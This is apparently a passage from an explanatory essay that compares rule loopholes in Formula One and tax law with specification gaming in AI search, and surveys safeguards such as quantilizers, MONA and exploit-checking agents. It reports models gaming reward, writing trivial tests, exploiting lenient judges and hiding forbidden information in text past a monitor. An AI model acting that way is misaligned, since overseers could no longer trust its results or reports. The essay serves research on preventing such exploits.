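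The car never raced again, though accounts differ on why. WhichCar reports that the constructors' association, to which the teams belonged, would have allowed it two more races, but the governing body banned it immediately. Murray has always denied this. He told Auto123 that officials measured the airflow and found the car legal, and that the constructors' association then pressed him and Bernie Ecclestone, Brabham's owner, to withdraw it. Murray has a stake in the story, but he told Motor Sport that he still has the officials' letter. Ecclestone also had good reason to give way, because his power in the sport rested on the association.

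Racer (2021) quotes Murray's later figures for the measurement, 60 per cent for cooling and 40 for downforce. Either split would pass his 50 per cent test. But the share of air that passes through a radiator is not a very good proxy for a fan's purpose. By Murray's account, he began with the need for suction and then looked for a way to make it legal. The measurement was accurate, since the fan did cool the engine, but it didn't capture the reason for fitting the fan.

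### The double diffuser

For the 2009 season the FIA, motor sport's governing body, changed the rules to make overtaking easier. A car leaves disturbed air behind it, which reduces the downforce of the car that follows. The FIA therefore restricted several parts, including the diffuser. This is the rising section at the back of the underside, and it helps create low pressure under the car. Bodywork visible from beneath in that area could be at most 175 millimetres above a reference level.

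Three Formula One teams (Brawn, Toyota and Williams) built a second diffuser above the first. The underside of the car had two levels, and the rules required a vertical surface between them only where one level lay directly above the other. The teams cut away the edges, which left gaps between several vertical surfaces and let air flow up to the upper diffuser. The height limit did not apply to the upper diffuser because the lower one hid it from view.

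Rival teams appealed. F1Technical's *Full diffuser decision of the FIA Court of Appeal* (2009) reproduces the judgment, which deals with their main arguments as follows:

- The rivals said that the surfaces had to be continuous and impervious. The court replied that each surface was, taken on its own. It accepted the odd consequence that one surface with a hole in it would be illegal, while two surfaces with a gap between them were legal.
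- They said that the design defeated the stated purpose of the rules, which was to reduce the effect of one car's wake on the next. The court held that a purpose can help to interpret an ambiguous rule but cannot override a clear one. It added that nobody had proved the wake was worse.
- They said that every other team would now have to pay for a similar design. The court held that this had no bearing on whether the cars were legal.

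The last complaint was accurate. In F1Technical's *We will accept the decision* (2009), Mario Theissen of BMW says that seven teams would have to invest heavily and that the ruling would not achieve the intended reduction in downforce. The teams could have avoided the problem. Autosport's *Brawn tabled diffuser 'fix' last year* reports that Ross Brawn proposed tighter rules in March 2008, but the other teams rejected them. Brawn admits he did not tell them what he was planning to build.

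Cost mattered much more in deciding what the rules should be. Autosport's *Banned* explains that the FIA allowed the design through 2009 and 2010 because all the teams had spent so much on it. For 2011 the teams agreed to require a continuous surface. Autosport's *Double diffusers banned from 2011* notes that this removed the slots that made the design work. Autosport's *Teams agree to ban F-ducts for 2011* reports that the teams feared the designs were getting out of control and did little for the racing.

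The best available measure of the design's benefit is an estimate, cited in Autosport's *Double diffusers set for Formula 1 ban*, that cars would be about a second a lap slower without it. The article also quotes an engineer, Mike Gascoyne, who supported the ban but did not think double diffusers had reduced overtaking. If he was right, the design had broken neither the text of the rules nor their main purpose, and its main drawback was that every team had to pay for it.

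### What the decisions turned on

Danger has not always led to a ban. Schneier mentions the curved hockey stick, which makes shots faster and more accurate but the game more dangerous. Players still use curved sticks, but the rules limit the curve. When officials otherwise like an invention, they seem to look for a safe amount of it, as with the 15-metre limit on swimming underwater in backstroke. Danger is a stronger reason for a ban when the invention has few benefits.

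It was harder to decide whether an invention defeated the purpose of the activity. The flop did not change the purpose of the high jump, which is to get over a bar. The winner of a backstroke race swum almost entirely underwater would still have been the fastest swimmer, but perhaps not the fastest at backstroke. More careful measurement could not settle this, because people had to decide what they wanted the race to test. That decision is especially difficult in Formula One because the sport is partly a contest between engineers, and an engineer who finds a gap in the rules has arguably shown the skill it rewards.

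The officials also let results stand when competitors had relied on the text of a rule. Lauda kept his win, Brawn's team kept its points and went on to win the championship, and the swimmers kept their records. The rule-makers then protected the purpose of each rule by changing its text for everyone.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "do not drive above 30 miles an hour", from standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". With a rule, lawmakers decide in advance what is allowed, and an official only has to check the driver's speed afterwards. A standard leaves most of that decision to a judge, who later determines what speed was reasonable on that road and in that weather.

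A rule lets people know in advance what is allowed, but they can also use it to work out exactly how far they can go. It will miss some harmful conduct that nobody foresaw and prohibit some harmless conduct. A standard covers unforeseen cases better, but people cannot be sure what it permits until somebody decides, and that person may decide badly.

The 175-millimetre limit was a rule. "Primary function" was closer to a standard, but Murray in effect made it a rule by reading it as "more than 50 per cent". A standard can also fail through weak enforcement. FINA's rules already prohibited any device that might aid speed, buoyancy or endurance, but FINA approved the swimsuits.

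Adding rules also has a drawback. In *Hacking Pickleball*, Schneier relays a description of how players find an action that no rule forbids, officials write a rule against it, and the rulebook gets longer while players look for the next gap. A search objective is a rule in this sense, because its designer sets it before the search begins and the program applies it mechanically.

### Tax schemes that meet the letter of the law

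British judges have begun to move from one approach towards the other in tax cases. In 1936 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, allowed the Duke of Westminster to reduce his tax by paying his gardener through a legal deed instead of ordinary wages. The case came to stand for the principle that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as the law allows.

By the 1970s advisers were selling ready-made tax schemes based on that principle. W. T. Ramsay Ltd, a farming company with a taxable gain, bought one. The scheme used a series of loans and share purchases to make one asset rise in value and another fall by about as much. The company claimed that the rise was exempt from tax and the fall was a deductible loss. Apart from the fees, its overall financial position was roughly unchanged.

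Each step was legally genuine, but in 1981 the House of Lords considered the series as a whole and found no real loss. It held that a loss created by one step and cancelled by another was not the kind Parliament had meant. The same reasoning would apply to the robot vacuum cleaner that punctures its own bag to collect the same dirt twice, since each collection is genuine but the robot removes no dirt over the whole day.

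Later cases both extended and limited the idea:

- In *Furniss v Dawson* (1984) the judges disregarded a step that had no commercial purpose apart from avoiding tax, even though the series did not end where it began.
- In *MacNiven v Westmoreland* (2001) the taxpayer won. A company had borrowed money from its main lender to pay that same lender interest, and the judges held that the interest had still been "paid" in the sense the statute intended. They treated the Ramsay approach as a way to interpret statutes, not as a separate rule against avoidance.
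- In *Scottish Provident* (2004) the parties had deliberately included a small risk that their scheme would not go through, so that they could deny it was a single plan. The judges ignored the risk because it had no commercial reason.

The scheme in the last case was designed in response to the earlier rulings, much as Ofria's digital organisms evolved to get around each new test. Since then, judges have asked what the statute was meant to cover, and then whether the transaction, viewed realistically, fits. The main difference from the diffuser judgment is that these judges turn to purpose more readily. They still begin with the text, and taxpayers win when the text and its purpose support their case.

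Some legislatures have gone further and passed a general anti-avoidance rule, which despite its name is a standard. Canada has had one since 1988. The United Kingdom's version, from 2013, applies to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The double wording is deliberate and means that the rule does not apply if informed people could reasonably disagree about whether a scheme was acceptable. The tax authority has to prove its case and must first get an independent panel's opinion. Courts can consider whether the steps were contrived, whether the scheme exploits a shortcoming in the law, and whether its result fits the policy behind the law. Since 2016, taxpayers who lose can face a penalty of 60 per cent of the tax at stake.

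The main objection is that people should be able to work out their tax before they act. The double test is meant to address this by exempting ordinary tax planning, though it probably also exempts some clever schemes.

Legislatures can also repair the particular rule, but often slowly. Schneier (2021), in *The Coming AI Hackers*, describes a drafting error in a 2017 American law that left some families of dead soldiers with surprise tax bills of $10,000 or more. Everyone agreed it was a mistake, but almost four years later Congress still had not fixed it.

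### How far the comparison with search holds

Murray knew the purpose of the rule on movable devices, and a court could have asked him about it. Schneier thinks the main difference between human hackers and AI is that people know when they are hacking. He argues that an AI system asked to design engine software that performs well and passes an emissions test might produce software that detects the test and cheats, even though the system has no concept of cheating. That was a fair description of most systems in 2021, and it still describes a program that only mutates numbers, but language models are trained on text that includes a good deal about cheating.

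Knowledge and the chance to ask questions also helped less in the human cases than one might hope. In 2009 a team could ask the FIA whether a new design was legal, but the court confirmed that asking was voluntary. A team that did ask had to supply drawings and its view of the long-term consequences. Brabham covered its fan with a dustbin lid in the pits. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to recognize an emissions test, and by Schneier's account they got away with it for over ten years. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed them by measuring the cars' emissions on the road, a method that would work equally well on a design produced by a search.

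The idea of responsibility applies poorly to search programs. A 60 per cent penalty deters taxpayers because they care about money and fear being caught. In a search program, a penalty is just another term in the score, and it has no effect on an exploit the evaluator fails to detect. The people who run the search can be held responsible, but they may not know about the exploit either.

FINA took nearly two years to get rid of the suits, while the search for the six-legged robot's gaits tried 40 million candidates in two weeks. But if a search runs in a sealed simulator, its designer can stop it, change the objective and start over, which FINA could not do.

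One reason to read rules literally is to protect people who relied on the text. The FIA's court protected teams that had spent money on that basis, and tax law protects people who need to plan. This reason doesn't usually apply to evolutionary search, because rejecting a candidate gait under a standard devised afterwards wrongs no one. Designers can therefore judge results by whether they serve the intended purpose, much more freely than a court can. The reason does apply when the search is part of a competition. Researchers who compare several search methods should score them all the same way, and a team that loses its result to a new rule has a legitimate complaint.

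The Ramsay approach carries over well to evolutionary search because it depends more on what a transaction achieves as a whole than on what the taxpayer intended. Allowing a limited amount of an invention also carries over well, although it requires something measurable to limit. The fusion physicists' objection to the auxiliary coils was also a familiar kind of ruling, since it rested on a cost that the existing rules did not cover.

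The comparison with search is weakest when it comes to who complains. Lotus and three other teams protested against the fan car, and Ferrari, Renault and Red Bull challenged the diffusers in court. Rivals have the expertise to spot a trick and a strong motive to report it. In a search, the losing candidates cannot protest, and a researcher who benefits from a high score has little incentive to protest for them. The outside programmers who tested Sakana's kernels came closest to filling the rivals' role.

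## Designing a search that blocks exploits and keeps discoveries

No rival will object to an exploit, so the designer of a search has to build in safeguards before running it. Nearly all safeguards also block some discoveries, but some block far fewer than others.

### Constraints and noise

The simplest way to block an exploit is to add a constraint. A constraint rules out no useful discoveries if every acceptable solution already satisfies it. For example, a schedule can safely be required to contain all 300 database transactions, because nobody could use one that left out 297 of them. But a constraint that describes the solution the designer expects can rule out discoveries, as when the usual fall limit for simulated humanoids kept the search from finding the gait on the hips. Designers can test a proposed rule by asking whether they would still reject a candidate that broke it but did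 everything else they wanted. If not, flagging such candidates is better than banning them.

Constraints only block exploits that somebody has thought of. Adding random errors to a simulator's sensors and motors can also block unforeseen exploits, if those exploits depend on exact conditions. Suppose a collision bug gives a robot 100 points whenever its foot lands on one exact spot, and ordinary walking earns 10. Without noise, the search can learn to hit the spot every time. If noise reduces that to one attempt in 50, the trick averages 2 points and the search favors walking. But a trick worth 1,000 points would still average 20 and beat walking, so a designer worried about bugs that give very large scores should use the median of several attempts instead of the mean.

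In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. They measured how much its real sensors and motors varied, then evolved controllers in simulation with no noise, the measured amount, or double that amount. The robot had to avoid obstacles in one task and approach a lamp in the other. They did five runs for each noise level and task, 30 in all, then loaded the controllers onto the real robot and judged by eye how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The measured amount of noise gave very good matches. However, the ratings were subjective, and the researchers point out that the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than most robots.

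Noise does not prevent a robust exploit such as flipping the red block, which works even if the agent's movements are a little off. Noise also penalizes legitimate solutions that need precision, even when the real machine is precise enough to carry them out.

Koos and colleagues developed a method that relies on a few physical trials instead. As *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) explains, the program occasionally runs a candidate on the real robot and records how far its behaviour differs from the simulation. It uses these trials to predict the difference for untested candidates, and the search favours those that perform well in simulation and are predicted to behave similarly on the robot. One gait found this way covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 in reality. The method steers the search away from simulator bugs without anyone having to find them, but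 also away from anything else the simulator models badly, presumably including gaits that work better on the real robot than in simulation.

### Evaluators that make different mistakes

A second evaluator helps only if it fails on different candidates from the first. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training in a rough simulator and testing in a more accurate one. This is much cheaper than building robots, though they admit it doesn't fully represent the real world. The second simulator could be the first with some physical constants changed, or the task rebuilt in a different physics engine. Changing the constants is easier, but a different engine is a better check because it is less likely to have the same bugs.

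Combining different kinds of check can also reduce both kinds of error at once. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) test AI agents on simulated phone tasks, such as updating contacts or booking a cab. Their verifier checks every action that changes something against a list of correct actions written by people. It requires exact matches for details such as identification numbers, uses a language model to judge free text, and separately checks timing, order and attempts to fool the judge. They compared it with a language model judging alone on 450 attempts that people had already labelled.

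| Verifier | Accepted attempts that were correct | Correct attempts that it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 53% | 83% |
| Combined checks | 99% | 95% |

The combined verifier let through far fewer failures and rejected fewer good attempts. It does not restrict how an agent looks up information, so the agent can explore in unusual ways, but any action that changes something has to match the list. An agent that reached the user's goal through a different set of changes would probably fail, so the verifier is suitable for booking cabs but less suitable for research.

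Held-out tests are cases that never influence selection. They should reject few real discoveries, because a solution that really works will usually work on new cases, but they use up data that could have guided the search. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded for the code according to how many of those tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on a held-out set of good tests.

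Those tests exposed the exploit but could not stop the model from learning it. If the researchers had added them to the reward, the tests would no longer have been held out. Held-out tests also have any fault that is in the program that scores them. The agent that flipped the red block would have passed any number of new trials scored by the height of the block's bottom face.

### Staying close to known behaviour

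Some designers distrust any solution too far from what people already do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announces a proposal of this kind by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute. The announcement gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, with nothing in its objective against causing a crash. Taylor's alternative is a quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a trusted reference set by the objective, then picks at random from the top fraction q. With q at 1 per cent, for instance, a search could draw 1,000 programs from a language model and choose one of the ten best at random. If a single exploit had the highest score, the search would choose it one time in ten instead of every time.

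*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares search to taking an apple from a large heap in which one is rotten. A random choice is very likely safe, but an optimizer with a flawed score might consistently pick the rotten one.

The mathematical guarantee takes three steps:

1. A quantilizer selects only from the top fraction q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the reference set.
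2. The expected harm from any action can therefore grow by at most the same factor.
3. If the average action in the reference set does hidden harm worth k, the quantilizer does at most k/q on average.

With q at 1 per cent, an exploit that people would try once in a million times has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being selected. But the same cap applies to discoveries, and an idea missing from the reference set can never be selected.

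Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on how the objective is wrong. The objective can overstate an action's true value, but there must be a known limit on how much it can understate it. Suppose that among ten equally common actions, one has a hidden benefit of 90 and nine have a hidden cost of 10. These hidden effects average to zero, but a quantilizer that takes the top tenth may always choose one of the nine. An unlimited hidden benefit could mask unlimited hidden costs. So the guarantee is weakest where an objective may overlook something very valuable, as it may in a search for discoveries.

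Carey also tried quantilizers in three simulated tasks with faulty objectives. In one, the objective rewarded a one-legged hopping robot for leaning forward, and an ordinary optimizer made it lean until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the optimizer in all three tasks. Compared with simply imitating the human demonstrations, the strictest quantilizer did much better with the hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Carey overstates these results in the abstract by writing that quantilization outperforms the baselines.

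*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects limits on how strongly an agent optimizes to reduce performance too much for the benefit they bring, because they weaken the agent everywhere, not only where it might cheat. *Embedded Agency* raises the more basic question of where a trusted reference set would come from, since people cannot supply good demonstrations of how to solve a problem they have never solved.

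### What a penalty for unusual moves costs

Designers of reinforcement learning often use a softer limit, in which the agent may do anything but loses reward for departing from a reference policy. In the standard version, the best policy chooses an action with probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(Q / b),

where Q is the action's value by the objective and b sets the strength of the penalty. A larger b keeps the agent closer to the reference. The advantage an unusual move m needs over a conventional move c follows directly:

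1. Dividing one probability by the other gives [ref(m) / ref(c)] × exp[(Q(m) − Q(c)) / b].
2. The two moves are equally likely when this ratio is 1, so Q(m) − Q(c) = b × ln[ref(c) / ref(m)].
3. If the reference probabilities are 1/10,000 and 1/2, the logarithm is ln 5,000, or about 8.5.

The unusual move therefore needs an advantage of about 8.5b to be as likely as the conventional one. DeepMind estimated the chance that a human would play Move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. If Q is the probability of winning and b is 0.01, such a move would have to raise the chance of winning by 8.5 percentage points. Few single moves between strong players raise it that much. If Move 37 raised it by 2 points (an invented figure), the program would play the conventional move about 680 times as often as Move 37. To make the two equally likely, the designer would have to reduce b to about 0.0023.

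The same penalty is much less effective against a large exploit. The required advantage grows only with the logarithm of rarity, so at b = 0.01 even a one-in-a-billion trick needs an advantage of just 20 points. A scoring bug that turned a likely loss into a recorded win would easily exceed that, so the penalty would suppress a modest improvement like Move 37 without stopping the bug.

The more people trust the evaluator, the weaker the penalty should be. In Go, a penalty would not help because the rules are exact. AlphaGo used estimates of human play mainly to decide which moves to examine first, and the estimates had less influence on a move the more often the program examined it. A search with a less reliable evaluator could do something similar by testing unusual candidates more thoroughly before accepting them. The extra tests take computing time, but unlike a fixed penalty, they do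 not lower a good candidate's score.

### Approval of each step

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn an early step whose only purpose is to set up an exploit later. MONA, a method from Farquhar and colleagues, instead credits each action only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The overseer must make that estimate without seeing how the action turns out.

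This should block plans like the NetHack agent's, since an overseer would hardly have approved eating a hallucinogenic corpse as a step towards finding the Oracle. In the programming experiment, an agent trained with MONA earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but wrote code that did better on the held-out tests. Both agents had the same feedback and differed only in that the ordinary agent's reward for passing tests also reinforced how it had written those tests.

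In another experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it did not learn to do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. The monitor that penalized mentions of nationality seems to have mattered little, since the model with ordinary training still hid the information in one experiment where the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions.

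The overseer must not base its approval on results. When the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used the outcome in place of the overseer's judgment, the hidden signals came back.

MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. A model can write code that recognizes the expected tests and returns stored answers, and an overseer would have to spot that directly. Evolutionary searches usually score finished candidates, so many of their exploits involve no earlier step that an overseer could reject.

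MONA severely limits discovery. Farquhar and colleagues say that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with it, because human experts did not see the move's point beforehand. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they would rather improve monitoring first. They present it as preparation for systems that people can no longer check. Approval during training could come from a prediction market or a whole research project instead of one person's quick opinion. Overseers with better foresight would let more good ideas through, but they would also require more resources.

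Designers can also apply the method by degrees, by varying how many steps of consequences an agent learns from. In a small grid world, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and could collect it twice by using one box to block a camera. Agents that learned from only one step pushed in a single box, as intended, while those that learned from many steps blocked the camera. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, agents needed to learn from more steps to do the task well, so a designer with a less accurate overseer must accept a greater risk of exploits.

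### A second agent that reads the code

In language-model-driven search, the search system can check candidate programs for exploits by reading their code. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe a system called Vesper that does this. One language-model agent improves a program, an evaluator scores it, and a second agent then reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper does not use programs flagged as exploits as parents of later ones.

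Vesper was tested on packing 26 circles into a unit square, where the score is the sum of the radii. Each condition had two runs with a budget of 40 million tokens.

| Model writing the programs | Second agent | Programs per run | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
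| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

Without the second agent, the top recorded score with the stronger model was over ten billion. Ishibashi and colleagues removed such results afterwards by ignoring every score above 3. That rule is safer than the CloudCast cut-off, because geometry shows that it cannot discard a valid packing:

1. The circles do not overlap, so their total area is at most 1.
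2. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all 26 circles are the same size.
3. Each radius is then at most √(1/(26π)), or about 0.1106, so the sum is at most about 2.88.

For this task, the free rule produced the same best score as the agent, so the figures do not support Ishibashi and colleagues' claim that the check improved the search with the stronger model. In another pair of conditions, where the agents could consult a database of earlier attempts, the best score was slightly lower with the check (2.63110 against 2.63599). Checking also used tokens and left the stronger model with about a quarter fewer programs. With only two runs per condition, small differences mean little either way.

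The agent could still be useful on other tasks. An exploit that scored 2.7 on the packing problem would pass the cut-off, and many problems have no known upper limit to use as a cut-off. Ishibashi and colleagues did not measure the agent's false alarms, so nobody knows how many legitimate programs it flagged. A language model may flag an unfamiliar method for the same reasons that Hodjat's team suspected the small multiplexer.

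They also conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The smaller model produced none that the agent noticed and the stronger one produced dozens, but comparing two models on one problem is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Predicting which flaw a search will exploit

A team that knows of several flaws in an evaluator may have time to fix only some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which flaw a language model exploits first. The model solved mathematics problems, and a second language model judged whether its answers matched the correct ones. Judges of this kind sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

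Lyu and colleagues predicted the first exploit from a quantity they call exposure. If p is how often the model produces a pattern before training, and f is how often the judge wrongly accepts it, then with 256 responses per training step

exposure = 256 × p × f.

A pattern's exposure is the number of times per step that it would earn an undeserved reward. For example, a pattern that the model produces 2 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. A pattern that the model produces only 0.5 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 90 per cent of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. Training should reinforce the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is worse at catching the second.

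The model rarely produced any of the patterns on its own, so the researchers planted 14 of them in its earlier training at different rates. Of the 36 main runs, 12 ended in exploitation. In all 12, the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure. In only six was it also the pattern the judge accepted most often. The judge's overall accuracy was also a poor predictor of exploitation. One judge was more accurate than the model it was developed from (97.9 per cent against 93.3), but training exploited it in all three comparable runs and exploited the less accurate model in only one.

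In four further runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a fixed rule and predicted which would win instead, and they were right in three. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that had won before, exploitation still occurred, but it started 10 and 20 steps later and used a different pattern. It makes sense to fix the flaw with the highest exposure first, but the team then has to recalculate exposure and fix the next one. Blocking a lone brace loses no discoveries, since it is never a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

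Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and gives more weight to a reward that few of them receive. On a hard problem, an accepted nonsense answer was often one of the few rewarded, so it counted for about 2.6 times as much as on an easy problem. A designer could therefore mix in easier problems, though people usually hope for discoveries on hard ones.

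These runs used a small model and known patterns, so the results may not extend to exploits that a model invents during training. Exposure also did not predict later takeovers, in which the first winner gave way to a pattern that the judge accepted more often. The runs had no penalty for departing from the starting policy, but a modest one might not have helped much. By the formula for unusual moves, a pattern with a starting rate of 2 per cent needs an advantage of only 3.2b to become as likely as an answer with a starting rate of 50 per cent.

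### Deleting suspects or setting them aside

Any filter will reject some discoveries, so it matters what happens to the rejects. In the invented search from earlier, 10 discoveries and 100 exploits beat the record. A filter that removes 99 per cent of the exploits and 30 per cent of the discoveries would leave 7 discoveries and 1 exploit. If the team deletes the 102 rejected candidates, it loses 3 discoveries for good. If it keeps them, a perfect reviewer could recover all 3 by examining all 102, which is 34 reviews per discovery. Reviewing the rejects is therefore worthwhile if a discovery is worth more than 34 times the cost of one review.

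Real reviewers make mistakes, and some of those have consequences. Let H be the harm done by an exploit that a reviewer wrongly releases. Suppose the reviewer recognizes 90 per cent of the discoveries and releases 2 per cent of the exploits. Then:

1. Reviewing the 102 rejects recovers 2.7 discoveries on average and releases about 2 exploits.
2. The review pays if 2.7V is more than 102c + 2H.
3. Dividing by 2.7 gives V > 38c + 0.73H, to within rounding.

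In a sandboxed mathematics search, H is usually small. If a review takes an expert one day, a discovery is worth 100 days of work, and a false discovery wastes 5 days, then the right-hand side is about 41 days and the review is well worth doing. For a system that controls machinery or spends money, H might be 1,000 days. The right-hand side is then about 770 days, and the team should not review the rejects.

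An exact verifier makes the mathematical case easier still, because rechecking a suspect result such as a cap set takes almost no time. But if an expert needs three days to check each long argument that lacks a formal proof, even a perfect reviewer needs about 100 days to recover one discovery.

The two groups should also review different candidates. One of the 8 candidates that passed the filter is an exploit, and a perfect reviewer who examines all 8 will catch it. Reviewing them is worthwhile if H is more than 8c. With the figures above, the team with the control system should clearly review the candidates it is about to use, while the mathematicians would do better to spend the time on the rejects. Mathematicians who were about to publish would presumably set H higher and check both.

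A team that lacks the resources to review its rejected candidates still has a reason to keep them, because a better reviewer may become available. If that reviewer released only 0.1 per cent of exploits, the threshold for the control system would fall from about 770 days to 75, and the same 102 candidates would be worth examining. Storage is cheap, but a candidate that contains a working attack on other people's computers needs to be stored securely.

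A team can also review a sample of the rejects to estimate how many discoveries its filter discards. In a random third of them (34 candidates), a careful reviewer would find one discovery on average. The reviewer would have a 29 per cent chance of finding none, so one sample without a discovery does not show that the filter discards none.

During the search, the program should not copy suspected exploits as if they were good solutions. But a suspected exploit that is really a discovery may also be a stepping stone to other solutions, and excluding it also excludes its descendants. One compromise is to let suspected exploits reproduce in a separate population with a different evaluator, and to return their descendants to the main population only if they also pass the original checks. This uses part of the search budget, and nobody seems to have measured whether the results justify it.

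### When the trial itself does harm

All of this assumes that a candidate does no damage until somebody releases it. If the search runs its candidates in the world, screening has to happen before they run. This favours strict constraints, quantilizers and approval of each step, even though they lose discoveries.

Ecoffet and colleagues use the term "selective discovery" for finding good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one. They propose a simple benchmark in which a search has to find as many new ways for a robot to move as it can without once testing a controller that drives it into a wall. A program could learn to predict crashes from candidates that nearly crashed, but it would have to avoid any candidate whose outcome was uncertain, and its predictions would be least accurate for the most unusual movements. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations for making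 open-ended search safe, and say it may be impossible to guarantee good results from intervening in a complex ecology.

A designer can avoid part of the problem by moving as much of the search as possible into a sandbox. The robot team did this when it evolved gaits in a simulator and tried only a handful on each damaged robot. The drawback was that a gait had to do well in the simulator before the team would try it on a real robot.
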